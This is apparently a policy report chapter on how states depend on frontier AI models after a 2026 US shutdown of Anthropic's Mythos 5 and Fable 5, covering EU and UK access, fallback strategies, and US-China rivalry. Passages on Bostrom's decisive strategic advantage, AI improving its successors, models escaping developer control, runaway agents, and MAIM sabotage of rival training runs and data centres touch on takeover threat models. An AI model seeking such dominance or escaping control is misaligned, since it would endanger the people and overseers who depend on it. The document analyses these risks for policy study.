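Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits this account because a few companies in one or two countries control access to it. In June the American government closed the chokepoint. The panopticon effect is also a risk, since a ministry that uses an American model to find the holes in its network also shows an American company where they are. When Anthropic first offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, they still had to settle what access the company would get to EU systems, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*.

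AI differs from SWIFT in ways that help the dependent state. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so a bank gains little by leaving on its own. An AI model works as well for one customer as for a million, and anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model. The June order was also poorly targeted. SWIFT could disconnect particular Iranian banks, whereas Anthropic had to cut off Americans as well.

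Some dependent states also control chokepoints of their own. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography, the technology for printing advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using such strengths in negotiations. But an export cutoff would take effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, American developers could keep using the chips they already had, while a ministry cut off from a hosted model would lose it immediately.

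### What Britain offers in return

Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview in April, and it gives developers skilled testing in exchange for such access. Before Fable 5 launched, the institute, the US government and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic cited this work when it disputed the June directive, so the developer also benefits from having test results from a source that outsiders trust more than the company itself.

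AISI can't fine a developer or block a release, which probably makes developers more willing to give it access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

But Britain gets access through goodwill and has no right to the next model. A person cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) said AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. OpenAI did give AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were among the strongest models.

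Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said in June that his country had responded to AI by building the brake. If he meant AISI, the complaint seems unfair, because AISI's testing is one of the few things Britain can offer in trade.

Britain is spending £2 billion to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 130 to 180. British firms are using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, planned for late 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic because, although it can buy computers, it can't buy a guarantee that American models will stay available.

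### How the EU got Mythos 5

In late May, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access. Months of argument followed over the type and scope of that access, and the June directive complicated the talks. On September 10 the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) notes that this was three months after the model's release to selected partners. It was also five months after Anthropic announced the original Mythos. Like AISI, ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1.

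Five months is within the range of lags AISI measured for open-weight models, so a delay that long can use up much of the head start that early access should give defenders.

ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra by September 11, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI had begun releasing it eight days earlier. OpenAI may be easier to deal with, but it also had less reason to keep Astra from a European agency because it was about to sell the model to the public. How much ENISA could learn depends on which version it received, because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

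The EU wants a more regular arrangement. In its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July, the European Commission promises a "European Blueprint" for secure access to advanced models and a platform on which hospitals, energy companies and public offices can test AI tools safely. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the EU would work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation and early warning. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she also promised more computing power but gave no figures. None of these plans gives ENISA a right of access to the next model.

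### What EU law can force a developer to do

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. It can evaluate a model under Article 92, and can require access to the model and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

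RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American executive order, whose threshold is classified. A developer can read the European rules and challenge a decision in court. However, the EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term, which leaves room for dispute.

In October the Commission asked all the major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about their safety precautions. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* describes such requests as the first step towards possible investigations.

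The Commission can use these powers on models that developers put on the European market, but it can't use them to force a developer to release one there. Its strongest measure, withdrawing a model from the market, would cut off European users, roughly as Washington did in June. A fine is a more practical threat, though a company that expects one may delay its European launch.

Even if the AI Office obtained access to a model, that would solve only part of the problem. The office could establish that the model's safeguards were weak, but a hospital in Lisbon still couldn't use the model to scan its own software.

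### France's warning

France responded to the June shutdown with some of the strongest language in Europe. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might become unavailable overnight. His minister for European affairs, Benjamin Haddad, said that Europe could not remain an open market for technology that others design, finance and control.

France's AI and Digital Council called the shutdown a "kill switch". Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* summarises the council's advice, which includes steering public contracts and tax incentives towards European products and recruiting foreign engineers hurt by the American restrictions. The council also warned that hosting a model on French soil may not protect it from an American block. This matters for any government buying data centres, because the owner of a closed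 American model must still obey the US government even if the model runs on a French server.

European researchers agreed that the shutdown should prompt Europe to act but disagreed on how, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", meaning joint investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with the United States on models like Mythos. He proposed that Europe secure access through contracts, tie that access to investment in data centres and back it with credible trade threats.

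Röttger is probably right about the next few years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that the French developer Mistral has "fallen far behind", and that Europe lacks both large data centres and the electricity to run them. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, whereas a single American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. But Röttger's proposal requires European governments to carry out a trade threat together, and they struggled to agree even on terms for one agency's access.

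### Bargains outside Europe

Other governments have mostly obtained hardware, partnerships or models they can adapt. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and secured a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. India has the government-supported Sarvam models, trained on Indian languages, and an Emirati-financed supercomputer that uses American chips. Japan is developing its own models for selected purposes but still relies on global supply chains. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

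Under all of these arrangements, governments still depend on foreign suppliers. About 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one, according to a Center for a New American Security index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Singapore can keep the Qwen models it already has, but Alibaba or the Chinese government could stop the release of new ones.

### A strategy in layers

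Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to combine several partial protections. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, where they give any.

| Layer | Cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of access | Diplomatic effort, and possibly concessions on trade or China | The producer state can break its promise in a crisis |
| Domestic control over where models run | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips come from abroad, and owners can still withdraw closed models |
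| Open-weight models as a fallback | Free weights, plus the hardware; under $10 million to adapt a model to a national language | They trail closed models in hacking, and new versions may stop |
| Pooled regional capacity | $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips | Members have to agree on money, sites and priorities |
| Talent and testing | Tens of millions of dollars a year for testing and training | Trained people can leave for better-paid work abroad |
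| Basic security | No general estimate | It gives little protection against flaws that nobody has fixed |

A useful guarantee would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and a remedy if the producer state breaks the guarantee. Advance notice may be the easiest term to obtain. If a ministry needs 30 days to move its work to another model, 30 days' notice prevents an interruption, even if the producer state keeps its full power to cut off access.

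The minimum hardware for this fallback would cost about $2–3 million. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, for Kimi K3, and the estimate uses the cost per chip implied by the table's figure for a large cluster. A budget of $100 million would buy roughly 30 to 50 such installations, before staff and running costs. The government should download the weights in advance, because access to a hosted copy can end as suddenly as access to a closed model. In July, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

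For a government that relies on foreign models, running its own backup model matters more than adding suppliers from the same country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company has a 5 per cent chance of failing its customers in a given year, and that the American government has a 5 per cent chance of cutting off every American model. A ministry with one American supplier then has nearly a 10 per cent chance of losing access. A second American supplier reduces this to 5.2 per cent, because the same order would stop both. If the ministry adds an open-weight model that runs on its own servers and works 95 per cent of the time, the chance of having no working model falls to about 0.3 per cent.

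The June directive affected only Anthropic, so a second American supplier would have been enough in that case. Woodward and Rogoyski would prefer the second supplier to come from a different producer state. For a European ministry that means China, and few ministries would want to send their security problems there.

A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

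### Why Europe built Galileo

Satellite navigation is a good test of whether governments will accept a promise of access instead of owning a technology. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments approved the main development funding for their own system, Galileo, in 2002, although GPS was free and had recently become more accurate. Russia revived its own system and China built one. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that when one state controls a capability, even its allies build their own version.

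A promise of continued access to a frontier model would be harder to believe than one about GPS. The American government owns the GPS satellites, so it alone has to keep the promise. A promise about a frontier model also depends on a private company, which answers to shareholders and creditors. Washington has cut Europe off from Fable 5, which it has never done with GPS.

Even so, Galileo is a poor precedent for a European Mythos. It first offered services in December 2016, and that was acceptable because a navigation signal designed in 2002 was still useful then. A frontier model falls behind within months. Since 2016, the cost of the final training run for such models has grown about 2.4 times a year. If that continued, a programme would need to spend about 80 times as much on each run after five years to stay at the frontier. Growth may be slowing, and matching an older model gets cheaper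 each year, but the falling cost only helps a determined state build a model that is already behind the frontier.

Galileo's later history also shows that ownership has limits. When the system failed for about a week in July 2019, receivers fell back on GPS. Members of a regional project still depend partly on promises from the other members. Britain helped pay for Galileo, then lost access to its encrypted service by leaving the EU.

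Assurances alone therefore look insufficient, but a government can become much safer by owning an adequate model and negotiating access to the best one, much as European phones now use both Galileo and GPS.

### Is basic security more important?

Many security specialists would rather fund basic security than model training, because the known AI hacking campaigns have mostly exploited old weaknesses. RUSI worries that the attention on frontier models distracts governments from login checks, phishing and the security of the software they buy. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that a country with little money would almost certainly gain more security today by spending it on protecting critical infrastructure than on training models.

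European data support them. In an ENISA survey, 45 per cent of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, and 43 per cent had run no security assessment in a year. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) adds that attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days. Providers that patch slowly expose their customers as well as themselves. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, but earlier access would have done little for these customers because many providers take longer than that to install a critical patch.

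The objection is much stronger against training a national model than against negotiating access to a foreign one. A national frontier model would cost billions that could otherwise pay for security staff and new equipment, while the talks over ENISA's access mainly took up officials' time.

Basic security also can't fix a zero-day, because there is no patch to install yet. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it before the attackers could use it.

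Countries without access to Big Sleep also benefited from that repair, as they do when Apple or Microsoft repairs its products. A government most needs direct access for software that only it uses, such as the code behind its tax system or its hospital records, because foreign intelligence services have plenty of reason to search that code and American companies have little.

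## How a lead affects rival states

China is the only other producer state, so it has more ways to respond to an American lead than most governments do. It can help its own developers catch up, win over customers that American companies lose, negotiate with Washington or, in theory, sabotage a project it fears. Which of these makes sense depends on how long the lead is and what the United States could do with it.

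### How far behind China is

Most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how long Chinese developers took to match each American advance. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
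| Epoch AI | General ability of Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Rosen and Covino | China's AI ecosystem and the American frontier | 7–8 months |
| AISI | Hacking skill of open-weight and closed models | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking skill of GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6–7 months |

AISI and Barry compared open-weight models with closed ones. The trailing open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed models were American, so the results also serve as estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones at hacking. None of the four estimates covers either country's unreleased models.

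China's lag in chips is much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in AI talks with China, said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. Bessent was defending his government's export policy, so he had reason to stress its success. A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models, because its companies can rent computing power abroad, use their chips more efficiently and distil stronger models.

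### What Chinese officials and scholars say

President Xi Jinping has mostly talked about AI as a shared risk. At the White House on September 24, he said China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He wanted them to use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". In Shenzhen on November 19, he called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

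These remarks are about AI in general, not about Mythos. Any country that was behind would have reason to make them, since it would gain if the leader became less vigilant. But Xi may also be sincere about the risks, because an American model that escapes its developer's control could attack Chinese systems as easily as American ones.

Scholars in China disagree about how much cooperation to expect. Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects "promising". Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's choice to compete.

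A commentator named Chen, who was more suspicious, told Asia Times in July that President Trump's friendliness was a tactic for the midterm elections and that Washington's containment policy would become more obvious afterwards. On November 16, about two weeks after the vote, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. The restrictions fit Chen's prediction, but they also followed a scandal at Nvidia that had strengthened the hawks in the administration. The talks on AI continued after the election, which fits his prediction less well.

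### Whose models other countries adopt

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave foreign customers a reason to look at Chinese models. American models already cost more than Chinese ones that are nearly as good, and sudden restrictions add to that disadvantage. Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological leadership, thinks that spreading American AI matters at least as much to the country's competitiveness as having the best model, because wide use brings market share and influence over technical standards.

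As Chinese models catch up, a smaller risk of a shutdown is enough to make a company stop using an American model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company earns $100,000 a month more with an American model than with a Chinese open-weight one, and that a sudden shutdown of the American model would cost it $600,000. The American model brings in an extra $1.2 million a year, so the company should keep it unless it expects at least two shutdowns a year. If the Chinese model improves until the difference is only $20,000 a month, the extra earnings fall to $240,000 a year, and a 40 per cent chance of one shutdown a year is enough to make the company switch.

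*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A ministry that builds its software around a Chinese model may stay with later versions even if access to American models becomes more reliable. But an open-weight model gives Beijing less control over its users than a hosted one would, because they keep their copies.

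Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States and would penalise those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforces this, countries that want AI computing on their own soil will have to turn to non-American companies. China could benefit from that demand only if it has chips to spare, and American chip controls make that harder.

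Rasser proposes a review agency, set up by law, that would check urgent claims in 72 hours and could order remedies ranging from a patch to a temporary shutdown. Allied governments could recognise its findings. He expects certification to become a selling point for American models. That seems plausible for allies, but a government that fears American pressure more than unsafe software would probably still want a model it can keep.

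### When a lead would be decisive

A lead in sales or influence is valuable, but some writers worry about a lead that would end the competition. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to achieve "complete world domination".

Bostrom argues that whether the leading project has competitors depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days or weeks, a second project is unlikely to be going through it at the same time, so even a small head start could leave the first project without a competitor. If it takes years, several projects will probably be going through it at once. He notes that in past races for important military technology, followers were typically a few months to a few years behind.

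A lead is decisive only if it is large, lasts long enough and can be used before others react. The American lead in hacking in 2026 is weak on all three.

A lead in AI hacking isn't enough on its own to conquer a nuclear power. Even if the NSA could break into every networked computer in China, China would still have its nuclear missiles, and an attack on the systems that control them might lead it to use them. The best public tests of AI hacking are also much easier than disarming a country, since even AISI's Zero Energy test has no human defenders.

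The lead is also short. China would probably catch up within four to eight months, and attackers often can't reuse an exploit.

Acting on the lead in time would also be difficult, because Anthropic had the model, the government had the authority to attack, and the two were in court against each other. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to dominate the world. Bostrom considers that case and suggests that an AI system might be less inhibited than a human government, which faces internal disagreement and doubts about whether its plan will work.

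A seven-month lag could matter far more if progress speeds up. The formula for time horizons implies that, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, the leader can do tasks 2.8 times as long. If AI improved its successors so quickly that the doubling time fell to one month, China could still be seven months behind but would face a much more powerful opponent, able to do tasks 128 times as long. Dario Amodei says that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, so rival states have some reason to think about this case now. The formula can't be used to predict when, or whether, the doubling time will fall that far.

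### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

A state that expects a rival to dominate it might act first to prevent this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, builds a theory of deterrence on this idea. If one state comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, it might use the system to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals might see sabotaging the project as safer than accepting either risk. If every state expects this response, each should be deterred from openly seeking dominance.

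"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could start by spying, then covertly damage training runs, and finally attack data centres or power plants. The paper argues that states already have many of the tools to do this. To make escalation less likely, it recommends that governments agree on the stages of escalation in advance and build data centres far from cities.

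The rival's decision can be written as a simple comparison. Let q be the chance, in the rival's judgement, that the project will lead to domination, V the harm that would do, r the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C the cost of the attack, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

r × q × V > C.

If V is 100, C is 20 and sabotage works half the time, the rival should attack once q passes 40 per cent. If sabotage works only a quarter of the time, q must pass 80 per cent. If the risk of war raises C to 60, sabotage that works half the time is never worthwhile, because q would have to exceed 100 per cent.

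#### Can the rival see the lead?

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, yet still seems to have overestimated its lead over OpenAI. A Chinese analyst who trusted Anthropic's estimate would have thought American AI capability was more concentrated in one company than it was.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot reliably judge a rival's AI progress by counting its chips and data centres, because a better method can produce a sudden improvement. A state that misses a breakthrough will strike too late, and one that wrongly believes its rival has made one may start a needless conflict. More spying might reduce these mistakes but make both sides more suspicious.

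In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states don't need perfect information, because large AI projects are hard to hide from determined spies. The security record of American developers supports this argument. An amateur group got access to Mythos on the day it was announced, and a professional intelligence service could presumably do better. A spy who can read a company's internal messages may learn about a lead before the company's own government does. But knowing that a model exists is easier than judging whether the next one will be decisive.

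#### Can it strike?

Some sabotage looks feasible, because China has capable state hackers, such as those behind the GTG-1002 campaign, and a training run has to work for weeks without serious errors. However, a developer can restore a damaged run from a saved copy. If China is seven months behind and each successful attack delays the leader by two months, China would need four successful attacks to catch up, and the leader will improve its security after the first.

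Data centres are easier to find than software, and the largest are too big to hide, but bombing one in Texas would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND question the comparison between nuclear deterrence and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects to deter it from seeking dominance. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM has to attack first, based on its judgement of what its rival might soon be able to do. This could encourage preventive war in a crisis.

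Supporters of deterrence by sabotage can argue that it requires only enough sabotage to make a bid for dominance unattractive, and that covert attacks carry less risk than missiles. This argument is strongest when a project needs many uninterrupted months. It is weaker if the last stage takes a few weeks, since there would be little time to repeat a failed attack.

#### Would anyone believe the threat?

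A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. China has not publicly said that it would sabotage an American AI project at any level of capability, and Xi publicly emphasizes cooperation. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer red lines, set far enough ahead of superintelligence to leave time for a response.

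Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line around AI systems that improve AI with little human involvement. This is sensible in principle, because that process could make a short lag decisive, but the boundary is blurred in practice. American developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, and no sabotage in response has become public. A line at fully automated research would be clearer on paper, but the research would happen inside a company's computers, where a rival would struggle to tell whether people were still in charge.

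MAIM therefore doesn't describe the competition in 2026 very well. A months-long lead in hacking gives China plenty of reasons to spy and catch up, but not enough reason to risk war. The theory is more convincing as a warning that a larger lead could provoke an attack even if the leader had no plan to dominate anyone.

### Widen the lead, spend it or trade it

The United States could respond by trying to extend its lead, by using the time that lead provides to work on defence and safety, or by giving up some of its advantage in return for limits on both sides.

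Bessent argues for widening the lead, which he calls the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in attacks. A longer lead would also leave more room for mistakes, and the leading country has more influence over how others use the technology. Restricting access to chips is the main way to widen the lead. In the simple cost model in which a follower's lag depends on its budget, doubling what Chinese developers pay for computing would add about six and a half months, nearly doubling a seven-month lag. The November rules are meant to close an obvious gap in the chip controls by covering overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent chips.

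This policy assumes that American restrictions affect the lag. The main problem, as Trump himself said, is that if America doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". China can also retaliate. According to NDTV, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. If the MAIM argument is right, successful restrictions are also dangerous, because a rival has more reason to attack as the gap grows.

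The argument for using up the lead is that it will disappear anyway, while the repairs made during it will remain. A power company that has fixed a flaw is still safe from it after Chinese models catch up. This assumes the lag lasts longer than the work. In the earlier example of a patch that takes 105 days to write and install, a seven-month lag leaves plenty of time and a four-month lag is barely enough, even if the patch reveals nothing to attackers. Research on controlling AI is harder to fit in, because the extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the lag. It might fit if American restraint also slowed Chinese developers, as the AI Futures Project argues.

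Trading part of the lead for an agreed limit makes most sense if the worst dangers come from AI systems that neither country controls, since staying ahead of China offers little protection from an American model that escapes control. The form of the limit affects how much of the lead remains. If both countries agree not to go beyond today's American level, China reaches it in seven months and the American lead is gone. If both instead halve their pace, China needs 14 months to reach that level, and the gap in ability stays the same. China therefore has reason to prefer the ceiling, while the United States has reason to prefer the equal slowdown.

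The lag also determines how long the leader has to detect cheating. If the United States paused and China secretly continued at full speed, China would catch up in seven months, so inspectors would have to discover the breach before then. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. A country that expects to catch up soon won't want to accept limits that keep it in second place.

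Using the lead to patch systems looks like the safest response to the hacking threat, because it works without Chinese agreement and even if the lead doesn't grow. It is also compatible with chip controls. Patches and a few extra months help much less against AI systems that might escape human control. For that risk, some kind of agreement would be worth a larger sacrifice if both sides could verify it.

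### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed mainly to talk. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Trump and Xi tried again in Beijing in May 2026, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterward that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

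American and Chinese teams discussed AI on September 20, during trade consultations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". According to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent said afterwards that he wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state hackers.

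Later that week, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). InfoCom, a Greek technology site, points out that the announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

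On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so the leaders at least met the November deadline. AsiaOne and KJZZ describe what the presidents agreed but mention no separate session of officials under the new dialogue, and it is unclear whether anyone exchanged testing methods.

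Trump, who had rejected guardrails in September, said on his return that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but he didn't explain what they would be. KJZZ notes that he was also under pressure from growing technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Bessent was more specific, reporting that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. They also have to decide which operations are major and how much a person must do, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved but has little control.

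Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two countries will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

#### What is safe to share

Experts interviewed by VOA expected the new channel to be used for different incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would likely trigger its use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings but many more of them. Under Chan's threshold, officials might not report an agent that had entered a hospital's network but had not yet damaged anything.

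Either threshold requires governments to know what their own companies are doing. Triolo says both would first need rules requiring developers to report serious incidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither country has an institution with both the technical skill to test models and authority over national security. Chinese officials might also reasonably hesitate to tell the NSA, which spies on their country, how an AI agent got into a Chinese network.

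The same problem exists in reverse, because a useful incident report explains which flaw the agent exploited, and the recipient could use that flaw against other systems. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives a crisis depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices instead of negotiations like those over nuclear arms. The talks would cover hacking, weapons-related misuse and reliability, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander also want senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Their limits on the agenda would protect the American lead but exclude access to technology, which Chen says China cares about most.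 Beijing might accept that exclusion in an agreement to share warnings about runaway agents, because both countries benefit from those. It would have much less reason to accept it in an agreement that limits what its own developers may build.
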